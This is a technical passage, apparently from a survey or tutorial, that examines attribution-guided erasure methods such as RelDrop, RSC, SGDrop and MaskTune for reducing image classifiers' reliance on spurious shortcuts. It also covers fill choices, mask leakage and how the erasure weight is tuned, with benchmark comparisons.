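Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores every pixel, so an engineer could erase the 10,000 highest-scoring pixels individually. If those pixels are scattered, this removes little information, as with random deletion, because the neighbouring pixels that remain tend to have similar values. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a correlation on CIFAR-10 of 0.89 between side-by-side pixels and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. Erasing a solid block removes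 more information but is less precise, since a rectangle over the grass can also cover the cow's legs.

Tiles are a compromise between the two. ICD (Intelligent Coarse Dropout), published in 2026 without benchmark results, erases the highest-scoring tiles of a grid, and its counterpart AICD erases the lowest-scoring ones.

The objective R + λR_E calls for an intact and an erased copy of every photograph, which roughly doubles the work of training. It is cheaper to erase each photograph with probability p and use it intact otherwise. The average loss is then

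(1 − p)R + pR_E,

which is the same objective, up to a constant factor, with λ = p/(1 − p).

### What a plain fill leaves behind

Most training code subtracts the dataset's average colour from each picture before the network receives it. Filling the hole with zeros makes it black if done before that step, or the average colour (a dull grey for ImageNet) if done after. Either fill removes everything inside the hole but leaves a conspicuous edge.

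Blurring alters the image less, often too little to remove the cue. A blurred meadow is still green, so if the network recognises grass by its colour, blurring removes almost none of that information. The blended fill in SS-CA has the same weakness, because three quarters of it is smoothed versions of the image. Blurring works better on cues made of fine detail, such as watermarks. Random noise removes both colour and texture, but a network can easily learn to recognise the noise because its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, which almost never happens in a photograph.

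To check a fill, the engineer can apply it to the marked region and compare the drop in the network's score with the drop from a uniform fill. If blurring the grass barely changes the score and painting it grey changes it a lot, the blur has probably left the cue in place. But some of the difference may arise because grey rectangles are rare in the network's training images.

### RelDrop: a random rectangle in a chosen place

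Random Erasing (Zhong et al., 2017) erases a rectangle of random size, shape and position. *Relevance-driven Input Dropout* (Gururaj, Grüne et al., 2025) introduces RelDrop, which keeps the random size and shape but centres the rectangle on the pixel that matters most to the network. Comparing RelDrop with Random Erasing therefore comes close to the random-erasing control.

RelDrop first computes an LRP map and adds up the scores of the three colour channels at each pixel. It rescales the sums R to

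(R + max|R|) / (2 max|R|),

which lies between 0 and 1 and gives a pixel with no relevance a value of 0.5. The rescaling does not change which pixel ranks first, so it has no effect on where the rectangle goes. RelDrop then draws an area S and a ratio r and sets

height = √(S × r), width = √(S / r).

The erased area can be up to 40% of the picture, and r lies between 0.3 and 1/0.3 (about 3.33). The fill is the dataset's average colour. RelDrop treats each training picture this way with probability 0.5.

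Suppose the draw for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives an area of 20% and a height-to-width ratio of 1.5. The rectangle's area is then 10,035 pixels, so it is 122.7 pixels high and 81.8 wide. Rounded to 123 by 82, it erases 10,086 pixels and leaves 40,090. If the most relevant pixel is in row 90 and column 100, the rectangle covers rows 29 to 151 and columns 59 to 140. In a batch of 128 photographs, about 64 would have a rectangle erased.

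Drawing r uniformly between 0.3 and 3.33 makes the rectangle taller than it is wide in 77% of draws. Drawing the logarithm of r uniformly instead corrects this. The printed procedure can also reject rectangles that would fit. It requires the central row plus the full height, and the central column plus the full width, to stay inside the picture, although the rectangle extends only half its height and width from its centre. If the most relevant pixel is in row 110, the procedure rejects the rectangle above because 110 + 123 = 233, even though the hole would end at row 171. Relevant pixels near the bottom right therefore get small rectangles, and in the extreme corner the procedure may never find one that it accepts. Cutting the rectangle off at the edge of the picture avoids this.

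Gururaj and colleagues keep some randomness because they expect training to converge less easily if the most informative features are always erased. With RelDrop, half the pictures keep all their evidence, and a small rectangle may remove only part of a cue.

RelDrop was tested by fine-tuning pretrained ResNets. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three network sizes for the CIFAR datasets and four for the others. The ResNets were not trained on the photographs in ImageNet-A, which earlier networks misclassified, or on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

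| Test set | No erasing | Random Erasing | RelDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.34 | 95.67 | 95.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.22 | 78.65 | 79.11 |
| ImageNet | 77.07 | 77.30 | 77.81 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.11 | 37.11 | 37.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 7.65 | 7.85 | 8.30 |

RelDrop did better than Random Erasing for every network on each of these test sets. On ImageNet it gained 0.74 points over no erasing, and 0.50 of these came from placing the rectangle on the relevant pixel. (The paper's text gives the total as 0.93, which does not match its table.) On renditions, targeted rectangles added 0.8 points, while random ones added nothing. This is better evidence for targeting than DeVries and Taylor had when they dropped targeting from Cutout.

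The gains are small, though, and the results for ImageNet and its variants come from a single training run per network. RelDrop also had an extra setting to tune, the constant that stabilises LRP. Gururaj and colleagues tried eight values on CIFAR-100 and used the best. With the worst value, RelDrop performed about as well as Random Erasing. It also takes 2 to 2.5 times as much computation. Because the comparison fixes the number of epochs, it doesn't show how well Random Erasing would do with the same amount of computation.

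None of the test sets contains a planted shortcut, but Gururaj and colleagues checked whether the networks relied more on the background after RelDrop. For each picture, they took as many top-scoring pixels as the object contains and measured the share that fell on the object. The average was 59.3% without erasing, 59.8% with Random Erasing and 59.9% with RelDrop. By this measure, targeted erasing did not increase reliance on the background and reduced it only slightly.

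### RelDrop on point clouds

RelDrop also works on point clouds, which describe the surface of an object as a set of points in space. With 1,024 points per object, the method erases single points by moving them to the origin. It erases a point if

αv + (1 − α)R ≥ 1 − β,

where R is the point's relevance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is a random number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the choice is random, and at α = 0 it depends only on relevance. Gururaj and colleagues describe β as the share of points erased, but that holds only for random erasing. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, the most relevant point disappears with probability 0.3, a point with a relevance of 0.8 disappears with probability 0.1, and a point below 0.7 never does.

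The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40, a collection of objects in 40 classes, averaged over the classes. Without erasing it was 89.18%.

| β | Relevance only | Half relevance, half random | Random only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89.92 | 89.71 | 89.07 |
| 0.5 | 87.95 | 89.65 | 89.34 |
| 0.85 | 55.74 | 53.24 | 88.65 |

Random erasing at β = 0.85 leaves about 154 points scattered over the whole object, and the network remains almost as accurate. The mixed rule at the same β erases every point with a relevance of 0.3 or more and at least 70% of the others, which may leave almost nothing to learn from. The case for randomness depends on the amount erased. Measuring accuracy per object and per class on ModelNet40 and a second collection, ShapeNet, gives four comparisons. At β = 0.15 the mixed rule was more accurate in two and the relevance-only rule in the other two, while at β = 0.5 the mixed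 rule was more accurate in all four. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

The best setting differed for intact and damaged objects. When the researchers removed points in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant, the network trained with the mixed rule at β = 0.15 stayed 5 to 6 percentage points ahead of the ordinary one until about 40% of the points were gone. The network trained at β = 0.5 started lower but led once a quarter were missing. "Removing" a point again meant moving it to the origin, so these networks had the advantage of having trained on the same kind of damage.

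### Patches from other pictures

Xiao and colleagues fill the erased region with parts of other photographs. They wanted to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet without losing its ability to handle other kinds of pictures. Their loss is the cross-entropy on intact pictures plus 30 times the squared difference between the tuned network's features and the original CLIP's features on altered pictures. They consider the original label unsuitable for the altered pictures because the mask may have removed the object.

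They compared three fills. In the first, the transformer doesn't receive the masked patches. In the second, the replacement patches come from the same positions in one other picture, and in the third, each comes from a different picture. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five test sets that differ from the training data, such as sketches and objects photographed from unusual angles.

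| Patches masked | No fill | One other picture | Several other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.2 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Lowest scores | 51.1 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
| Highest scores (object) | 51.9 | 53.1 | 52.6 |

Most of the improvement came from matching CLIP's features on intact pictures, which raised the score from 44.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 51.3%. The best mask and fill added another 1.8 points. Filling from one other picture added 1.2 to 1.5 points over no fill, whichever patches were masked. Masking the highest-scoring patches instead of random ones added 0.4 to 0.7 points. As in SS-CA, the fill mattered more than the choice of region.

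Because complement-mask augmentation keeps the original label, filling the erased region with part of another picture is a stronger intervention than leaving it blank. In Model B, the shortcut had a value of 0 in every erased example, so its weight received no gradient from them. If the fill instead sets the shortcut to +1 or −1 at random, the shortcut is misleading half the time, and the weight that minimises the loss on these examples is zero. Replacing the grass behind a cow with a piece of beach or road works this way.

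The same pressure applies to whatever the mask covers. If it covers the cow's head and the fill contains a horse's head, the label "cow" trains the network to disregard heads. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they fill masked regions without regard to what the borrowed patches contain. An engineer who keeps the original label can reduce the risk by borrowing only patches with low attribution scores, which are less likely to show another animal, and by checking a sample of the filled images.

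### Erasing inside the network

The engineer can also erase the network's internal features and leave the photograph intact. In Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), Huang and colleagues work on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, which holds 512 features at each of 49 positions. They compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to these features and average it over the features at each position. They then rank the positions by this average and set all the features in the top third to zero. A second version averages each feature's gradient over the positions instead, and zeroes the top third of the features everywhere. The full method erases features for a third of the pictures in each batch and uses each version with probability one half.

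The main tests of RSC used PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. A network trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. With the smallest ResNet, average accuracy was 79.9% for ERM, 81.2% when features were dropped at random, 82.9% when the features with the highest activations were dropped and 85.2% for RSC. RSC's gain over ERM was largest on sketches, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 80.9%. Accuracy on photographs fell by 0.3 points.

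The amount erased had a moderate effect on accuracy. With only the version that drops positions, accuracy was 83.2% when a fifth of the positions were dropped, 84.0% for a third, 82.9% for half and 82.0% for two thirds. Varying the share of altered pictures from a quarter to half of the batch changed the average by at most 0.4 points. Huang and colleagues chose their settings using these accuracies, which were measured on the test styles, so the reported gains are probably too high.

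Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed with this kind of problem in mind. It is a common benchmark for methods meant to work on unfamiliar kinds of images. Each method gets 20 randomly drawn settings for each test domain. The main results use settings chosen without the test domain, and the whole study is run three times. Their ERM, with a larger ResNet and stronger standard augmentation, reached 85.7% on PACS. Huang and colleagues had reported 83.3% for ERM and 87.8% for RSC with a network of the same size, so better training of the baseline alone closed about half the gap.

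Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz added RSC to the 2021 edition of DomainBed, which compared fourteen algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions. None beat ERM by more than one point, so RSC's earlier 4.5-point advantage on PACS with the larger network did not hold in general. DomainBed mostly tests changes of style and source, so these results do not settle whether RSC helps against a single strong shortcut.

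SGDrop, by Bertoin and colleagues, erases far less. It multiplies each feature from a late layer by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and erases the 1% of features with the largest products, about 250 out of 25,000 in VGG16, an older convolutional network. To keep the masks steady, it computes them from a running average of the network's recent parameters. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, VGG16's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 81.0%, and ResNet-50's from 75.0% to 77.5%. On the full ImageNet without other augmentation, VGG16 rose from 39.5% to 58.8%, but ResNet-50 showed no significant gain.

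The share of features that can be erased safely also depends on the architecture. In a separate test on Imagenette, raising the share from 1% to 5% cut VGG16's accuracy from 72.6% to 18.3%, while ResNet-50 stayed near 73% even with 10% erased. The main comparisons used ordinary dropout at 50%, so they do not show what erasing 1% of the features at random would have done.

Erasing late features takes less compute, because the gradient only has to pass back through the last part of the network. SGDrop adds about a third to training time. Erasing late features also removes the need to choose a fill value, since zero is an ordinary value for features that have passed through the usual activation function.

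By the last layer, however, some of the grass's influence may have moved to positions over the cow. Suppose grass contributes 1.0 to the "cow" score at each of ten marked positions and 0.4 at each of the other 39, for a total of 25.6. Zeroing the ten positions leaves 15.6, or 61% of the grass's influence. Gururaj and colleagues give this as their reason for erasing the input, where a removed pixel cannot reach the output by another path. Late erasing can still reduce a network's reliance on a few features, which is the purpose of SGDrop, but it is a weaker way to withhold a particular cue.

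### When the hole gives away the label

The outline of the erased region can itself become a cue. Rong and colleagues computed masks for CIFAR-10 with several attribution methods and trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. A network that used this outline would have a smaller reliance gap without having learned anything new about the objects it classifies. Basing the map on the predicted class instead of the label offers little protection late in training, when the two nearly always agree on the training images.

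Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For the erased picture x̃, the class C and the mask M,

I(x̃; C) = I(x̃; C given M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C given x̃).

The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, and the second is the information about the class in the mask. The third cancels the second if the mask cannot be inferred from the picture. Suppose two classes are equally common, the hole is always on the left for one and on the right for the other, and the remaining pixels are uninformative. The first term is then 0 and the second is 1 bit. A grey fill makes the hole's position visible, so the third term is 0 and the class can be determined from the picture. If the fill were undetectable, the third term would be 1 bit and the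 picture would contain no information about the class.

Filling the erased region with the average colour is close to the worst choice, because a small network trained to spot the filled pixels made almost no mistakes. The augmentation then adds a shortcut of its own. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this leak as a spurious correlation between mask and label.

Rong and colleagues' remedy is part of ROAD ("remove and debias"), their test for attribution methods. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If the direct neighbours have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves their equations together. The small network was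 then much worse at identifying the original pixels.

Repeated averaging works best for scattered pixels, the case Rong and colleagues tested. Inside a large rectangle, it produces a smooth patch that a network can still recognise. It also takes its colours from the edge of the hole, so a hole in the middle of a meadow turns green again. A fill that hides the hole well may therefore restore the cue the engineer wanted to remove.

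*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* gives another reason not to rely on the fill alone. Smoothing an attribution map cannot add information about the network, but it improved the map's ROAD score in most comparisons, so the shape of the mask still affected the results.

The alternative is to make the mask itself less informative. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, trained one network to show as little of each picture as possible and another to classify the picture from what was visible. Each picture contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 4 and four solid rectangles. The first network learned to encode the digit in which rectangles it showed, often without showing any of the digit, and the classifier was right about 99% of the time. When the researchers uncovered one more random rectangle in each picture, accuracy fell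 to about 33% for some digits. They then trained new networks, uncovering random rectangles throughout training. The new networks' masks showed mainly the digit, and accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit.

The size of a mask can also reveal the class. In photographs of house numbers, where the task was to count the digits, the masks left most of the picture visible when there was one digit and almost none when there were four. The amount visible alone predicted the count with 59% accuracy, only 3 points below the classifier that saw the masked pictures. Random rectangles again moved the masks onto the digits.

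In these experiments, training rewarded the first network for passing on the class through the mask. Complement-mask augmentation holds the mask constant, so training doesn't push it to encode the class, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that attribution masks can reveal the class anyway. Uncovering random parts of the hole would risk showing the shortcut again, so erasing an additional random rectangle elsewhere is safer. Rectangles of random size and shape, as in RelDrop, also hide the outline of the cue, though not its position. To check whether the masks still reveal the class, the engineer can train a small classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did. If it does much better than chance, the masks need more randomness.

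### When erased pictures look like nothing real

A network processes a grey rectangle as part of the scene, perhaps as a wall or screen, so the unfamiliar fill causes some of the loss on an erased picture. Researchers call this missingness bias. It can distort the choice of mask when a method such as SS-CA erases regions and measures the effect. In training, some of the learning can go into handling rectangles that will never appear in use.

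A more natural fill reduces the problem. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by erasing the highest-scoring pixels, once with networks retrained on the erased pictures and once with the original network. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.15 with the average-colour fill to 0.84 with the neighbour-averaging fill, which they attribute partly to the erased pictures looking more like ordinary ones. With a transformer, a more direct solution is to leave the erased patches out of the input, as in the "no fill" version that Xiao and colleagues tested.

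If the cue is a colour that a natural fill would restore, the engineer can keep a flat fill and briefly train the network on randomly placed holes, as in the test for neglected cues, before computing the first masks.

Many convolutional networks, including standard ResNets, need one more correction because they use batch normalisation. This rescales each feature by its average and spread in the current batch and stores running values for use at test time. If half the photographs have a fifth of their pixels set to the average colour, the variance of the input falls by about 10%, and the stored values no longer match intact photographs. Recomputing them on intact training photographs after training removes the mismatch without changing the network's weights.

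## Setting the weight and the timing

After choosing a mask and a fill, the engineer still has to decide when erased photographs enter training and how much they count. They can enter at the first step, after a warm-up on intact photographs, or after ordinary training has finished. In the first two cases, the erasure weight λ sets their influence. In the last case, λ is optional, and the learning rate and number of steps can determine how much the erased photographs count instead.

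### Three schedules

One procedure covers the first two schedules. W is the number of warm-up steps.

```
for each training step t = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    draw a batch of photographs x with labels y
    loss = average cross-entropy of f(x) against y
    if t > W:
        compute an attribution map for the class f predicts on each x
        M = 1 on the highest-scoring regions, 0 elsewhere
        x_erased = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ fill
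        loss = loss + λ × average cross-entropy of f(x_erased) against y
    change the parameters to lower the loss, holding M constant
```

With W = 0, the network trains on erased photographs throughout. The third schedule separates the two kinds of training. This is the version that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use in MaskTune:

```
train f on intact photographs in the ordinary way
for each training photograph x:
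    A = attribution map of f for the class it predicts
    M = 1 where A > mean(A) + 2 × standard deviation(A), 0 elsewhere
    store x_erased = (1 − M) ⊙ x with its original label
for one epoch, at a small learning rate:
    train f on the stored photographs only
```

The first schedule roughly doubles the computation needed for training. If ordinary training takes 20 epochs (passes through the data), the third schedule adds about 10% at most, for computing the masks and tuning for one epoch.

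### Early masks and stale masks

When training starts from scratch, the final layer's weights are random, so both the predicted class and its attribution map are arbitrary. Computing the maps at this stage takes extra compute and gives little more benefit than random erasing. A pretrained network already has useful features, but its new final layer is still random, so it also needs a warm-up, though perhaps a shorter one.

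To decide when to start using the masks, the engineer can erase the attended regions of some held-out photographs and compare the loss with that from erasing random regions of the same size. The masks are not worth using until erasing the attended regions raises the loss clearly more. SS-CA has no explicit warm-up, but the gate that Chen and colleagues apply to erased pictures has a similar effect. It accepts an erased picture only if the network predicts the true class, and a network guessing among 100 classes does so for only about one picture in a hundred.

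A long warm-up also has a drawback. Networks often learn a shortcut before the core cue, so the map may mark the grass early in training and the cow by the end. An engineer who wants to erase the grass should look at masks from several points in training before choosing W.

Stored masks go out of date as the network changes. Suppose the stored masks cover the grass, and the network learns to use a fence instead. The loss on photographs erased with the stored masks may fall to 0.05, so they contribute almost no gradient, while fresh masks over the fence would give a loss of 0.80. A large difference between these two losses suggests that the stored masks are stale. Recomputing them fixes this but uncovers the grass again.

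### Why long tuning on erased photographs causes forgetting

MaskTune's second stage computes the loss only on erased photographs, so it does not penalise the network for getting worse at intact ones. This tuning left the erased cue's weight unchanged in Model B, which is linear, but in a deep network different cues share filters. If one filter responds to both brown fur and dry grass, a change that reduces the loss on erased photographs can damage its response to either.

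These changes build up with each epoch, with no intact photographs to correct them. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that a large learning rate or more than one epoch made the network forget discriminative features it had learned in ordinary training. Forgetting the grass might help, but the network can also forget the cow's head wherever the masks covered it.

The engineer can reduce forgetting by keeping intact photographs in the tuning batches, which restores the objective R + λR_E, or by stopping when accuracy on intact held-out photographs starts to drop. A third option is to tune only the final layer, which leaves the features unchanged. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives a reason to expect this to work. It reports experiments on networks trained with pictures that join an easy image to a harder one. Even when a network got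 every picture in its worst group wrong, a simple classifier trained on its internal features could still recover the core cue. Its method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains the final layer on data with equal numbers from every group.

### How MaskTune chooses its masks

MaskTune computes its maps with XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, and fills the erased regions with zeros. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tried thresholds at the mean and at one and three standard deviations above it. The two lower thresholds erased a large part of the picture, and the highest erased very little.

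If four of the 49 cells in a map score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the mean is 0.165 and the standard deviation is 0.219. The threshold is then 0.60, so the rule erases those four cells. But the rule can never erase more than a fifth of the map, because at most a fifth of any set of numbers can be more than two standard deviations above the mean. If grass fills 20 cells that score 1 and the others score 0, the threshold is 1.39 and the rule erases nothing. The rule therefore suits small, concentrated cues much better than wide backgrounds.

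Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also acknowledge that a mask cannot isolate a cue spread over the whole picture, such as the slight shift in every pixel value that some cameras and medical devices introduce.

### What MaskTune achieved in its own tests

The first experiment used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. In training, 99% of the first class and 1% of the second had a small blue square in the top left corner. In the biased test set, every digit from 5 to 9 had the square and no other digit did. MaskTune scored 98.26% on this set, and training with randomly placed masks scored 59.06%. On digits without squares, MaskTune scored 98.46% and random masking scored 91.02%.

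This is strong evidence for targeting, but the task was unusually hard for random masks. Each mask was a square window up to 14 pixels wide, half the picture's width. If a 14-pixel window must stay inside the 28 by 28 picture, it has 225 possible positions, and only one covers the corner pixel. Random masks therefore almost never hid the whole blue square. They would be more likely to remove part of a large cue, such as grass.

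The table shows percentage accuracy in the other tests. The Background Challenge takes objects from nine groups of ImageNet classes and changes or removes their backgrounds.

| Test | ERM | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 47.2 | 78.0 |
| CelebA, average | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| Corrected Waterbirds, worst group | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Corrected Waterbirds, average | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Background Challenge, original pictures | 96.3 | 95.6 |
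| Background from the same class | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| Random background | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| Object only | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet | 78.86 | 78.21 |

On CelebA, the best earlier method that used no group labels had reached 55.0%. MaskTune came close to methods that use group labels to choose their settings, the best of which reached 83.2%. On the Background Challenge, the drop in accuracy from a same-class background to a random one shrank only from 14.2 to 12.5 points, so the network still relied on backgrounds.

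Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected Waterbirds before using it. Some background photographs already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird, and some species had the wrong label. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8% on the corrected data, compared with the 60% reported for the original. Correcting the data thus made a much larger difference than MaskTune, which added 5.6 points. GroupDRO, which uses group labels to reduce the worst group's loss during training, reached 89.3% on the corrected data.

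Running MaskTune on ImageNet tests whether it does harm when nobody has identified a shortcut. Average accuracy fell by only 0.65 points, but accuracy on some classes changed a lot. On "projectile, missile", for example, it rose from 25% to 80%. ImageNet also has a separate class called "missile", so part of that rise may come from the network switching between two nearly identical labels. Because the average fell, losses in other classes must have outweighed such gains.

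### Several shortcuts

MaskTune can run for several rounds, computing new masks from the tuned network each time. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested this by adding two coloured patches to the digits as separate shortcuts. One version kept the old masks and added the new ones, while the other applied only the newest masks to the original, unmasked images. The table shows percentage accuracy on the biased test.

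| Rounds | Old masks kept | Newest masks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.68 | 28.08 |
| 2 | 97.01 | 30.69 |
| 3 | 98.88 | 24.91 |

The two versions are identical in the first round, so the difference there is only variation between runs. In the second round, keeping the old masks hides both patches, so the network has to use the digit. With only the newest masks, the first patch is visible again, and the network can go back to using it. An engineer who refreshes masks during mixed training could keep the old ones for the same reason, as long as enough of the picture remains. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the erased training data.

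### Using both networks to abstain

The original and tuned networks may rely on different cues, so their disagreement can be a warning. MaskTune multiplies the two networks' probabilities for each class and gives an answer only if the highest product exceeds a threshold. The engineer sets the threshold on held-out data so that the classifier answers a chosen share of cases, called its coverage.

Suppose the original network gives "cow" a probability of 0.98 for a cow on grass and the tuned network gives it 0.90. The product is 0.88, and with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier predicts "cow". For a horse on grass, the original network might give "cow" 0.95 and "horse" 0.04, while the tuned network gives them 0.10 and 0.85. The products are 0.095 and 0.034, so the classifier abstains. This avoids an error but also discards the tuned network's correct prediction.

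A proposition in the paper describes when two such models agree. It considers linear regression with more features than examples, where training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Let s be the masked feature, z the remaining features, and β the smallest weights that predict s from z in the training data. If the first model uses s, then the models trained with and without s agree on a new example exactly when

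s = β·z.

If the cow's features predict grass in training, the models agree on a new cow only when the grass is there as predicted. The models can agree and both be wrong, since they could rely on cues that fail together. The second model here is trained from scratch without s, whereas MaskTune fine-tunes an existing network for one epoch.

On CIFAR-10, MaskTune's error was 6.54% at 95% coverage, compared with 6.98% for the best earlier method. At 90% coverage, it was 4.74%, compared with 4.67%. Results on house numbers and on cats and dogs were similarly close. These datasets had no planted shortcut, and combining two networks often reduces errors even without masking. A comparison with a pair of ordinarily trained networks would show how much the masks contributed.

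### What the complexity proposition proves

The paper's other proposition concerns a measure of model complexity, C. It assumes that training always returns the least complex model with zero loss on the training data. If the original and tuned models both fit those data, then

C(tuned) ≥ C(original).

The proof has one step. Training could have produced the tuned model in the first stage but produced the original instead, so the original cannot be more complex. This argument doesn't depend on where the mask was, so it holds equally for random masks. It also holds for a network that memorised every photograph. It doesn't rule out the two models being equally complex, or show that the tuned model uses a core cue. The case for MaskTune therefore depends on its experiments.

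### How MaskTune did in later comparisons

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that the attended region is the shortcut in *Decompose-and-Compose*. In networks trained with ERM on Waterbirds, the average XGrad-CAM score was higher for pixels on the bird than for background pixels. On Dominoes, a set of digit-and-vehicle images in which the digit matches the label 90% of the time, the average was higher for the digit. The part a network attends to more therefore depends on how easily each part predicts the label across the dataset.

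One method cuts pictures up and recombines them. It uses only pictures with a low loss, because the attribution map for a badly classified picture may not mark evidence for the correct label. For each picture, it hides more and more of the pixels that score lowest on the map and finds the point where the loss starts to rise sharply, which separates the part the network needs from the rest. It then combines one part of the picture with the complementary part of a picture from another class, and trains the final layer on both intact and combined pictures.

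The method also has to decide which part should carry the label. If it is the unattended part, the procedure amounts to complement-mask augmentation with a fill from another class. *Decompose-and-Compose* tried both options and reports worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| Dataset | Label follows the attended part | Label follows the unattended part |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4 | 22.6 |
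| MetaShift | 79.0 | 45.0 |
| CelebA | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| Dominoes | 19.6 | 89.2 |

MetaShift contains cats and dogs in varying surroundings. A wrong choice badly hurt performance on three of the four datasets, and Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues needed group labels on the validation data to choose correctly. MaskTune is always built on the assumption that the unattended part should carry the label, but its errors are milder because it erases less of the picture and does not paste in evidence for another class.

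Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also ran MaskTune. Its worst-group accuracy was 79.4% on CelebA, compared with 41.7% for ERM, and 66.3% on MetaShift, compared with 61.3%, though its MetaShift results had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs. On Dominoes, MaskTune reached 65.8%, below ERM's 72.8%, even though the network there attended mainly to the shortcut. The threshold rule may partly explain this, since the digit fills half of each picture and the rule can erase only a fifth of the map.

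The CelebA result broadly confirms the original 78.0%, but Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues balanced the two hair-colour classes for that run. The worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, so balancing could explain part of the gain. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that giving the classes equal weight did better on average than Just Train Twice (JTT), a method that gives extra weight to examples a first network misclassified. MaskTune is therefore best compared with ERM on class-balanced data.

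On Waterbirds, the comparison table marks MaskTune's 86.4% as a rerun, but the figure and its spread match the original paper exactly. The 86.4% appears to come from the corrected dataset, while the ERM figure beside it, 70.8%, is much closer to results on the uncorrected one. Later papers repeat the problem. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) took its MaskTune figures from the original paper. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), the most recent comparison, lists the same 86.4% and 78.0%, and the 66.3% for MetaShift.

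| Waterbirds comparison | ERM | MaskTune | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | 80.8 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 76.8 | 86.4 | 9.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2 | 86.4 | 13.2 |
| Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues | 70.8 | 86.4 | 15.6 |

Only the first row clearly compares the methods on the same data, so 5.6 points is the best estimate of the gain. Other recent work, such as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which compares eight earlier methods, leaves MaskTune out.

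Differences in model selection also affect these rankings. *Decompose-and-Compose* reached 92.3% on Waterbirds and 81.9% on CelebA, but it chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data, which MaskTune does not use. SAGE reached 89.5% and 85.7% on the same datasets without group labels. It clusters the training images of each class and trains an image generator to produce more images from the rare clusters.

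### Tuning λ without counterexamples

The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the best held-out accuracy. If the shortcut works in the held-out data, this favours the network that best exploits the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (JTT, 2021) found that tuning methods for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy greatly reduced their worst-group accuracy. For JTT on CelebA, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, which is below the 47.2% that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list for ERM.

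The selection criterion may also explain why published weights differ so much. SS-CA's best λ was 0.03, chosen by accuracy on ordinary pictures. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose the weight on their combined pictures and settled on values from 5 to 10, or 83% to 91% of the total weight. The methods also differ in other ways, including what they train and how they fill the pictures. Even so, copying either value is risky without checking how it was chosen. A method that trains without group labels may still have used them for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selected every method it compared by worst-group accuracy.

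If the data contain a few unlabelled exceptions, the engineer can try to find them. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training pictures by their internal features, assigns validation pictures to the clusters, and tunes on the worst cluster. Chakraborty and colleagues cluster attribution maps instead, which could separate cows that the network recognises by grass from those it recognises by shape. When group labels are missing, *Change is Hard* (2023) uses a cruder substitute, accuracy on the worst class, which works only if failures are common enough to lower a whole class's accuracy.

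Small groups make these scores noisy. With 20 pictures in the worst group and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 9 points, so the best-looking λ may have scored highest by chance. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that with little validation data, tuning on the overall loss was often more reliable. That is risky when using the shortcut lowers the overall loss, so it is better to pool several clusters or repeat the runs.

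Unlabelled pictures from the setting where the network will be used can also help in choosing λ. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023) starts with several trained networks and uses their confidence to choose one for each new picture. In a test with six JTT networks on Waterbirds, the network it chose most often for a group was the most accurate on that group, or nearly so. An engineer could compare networks trained with different λ in the same way, although a network that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence.

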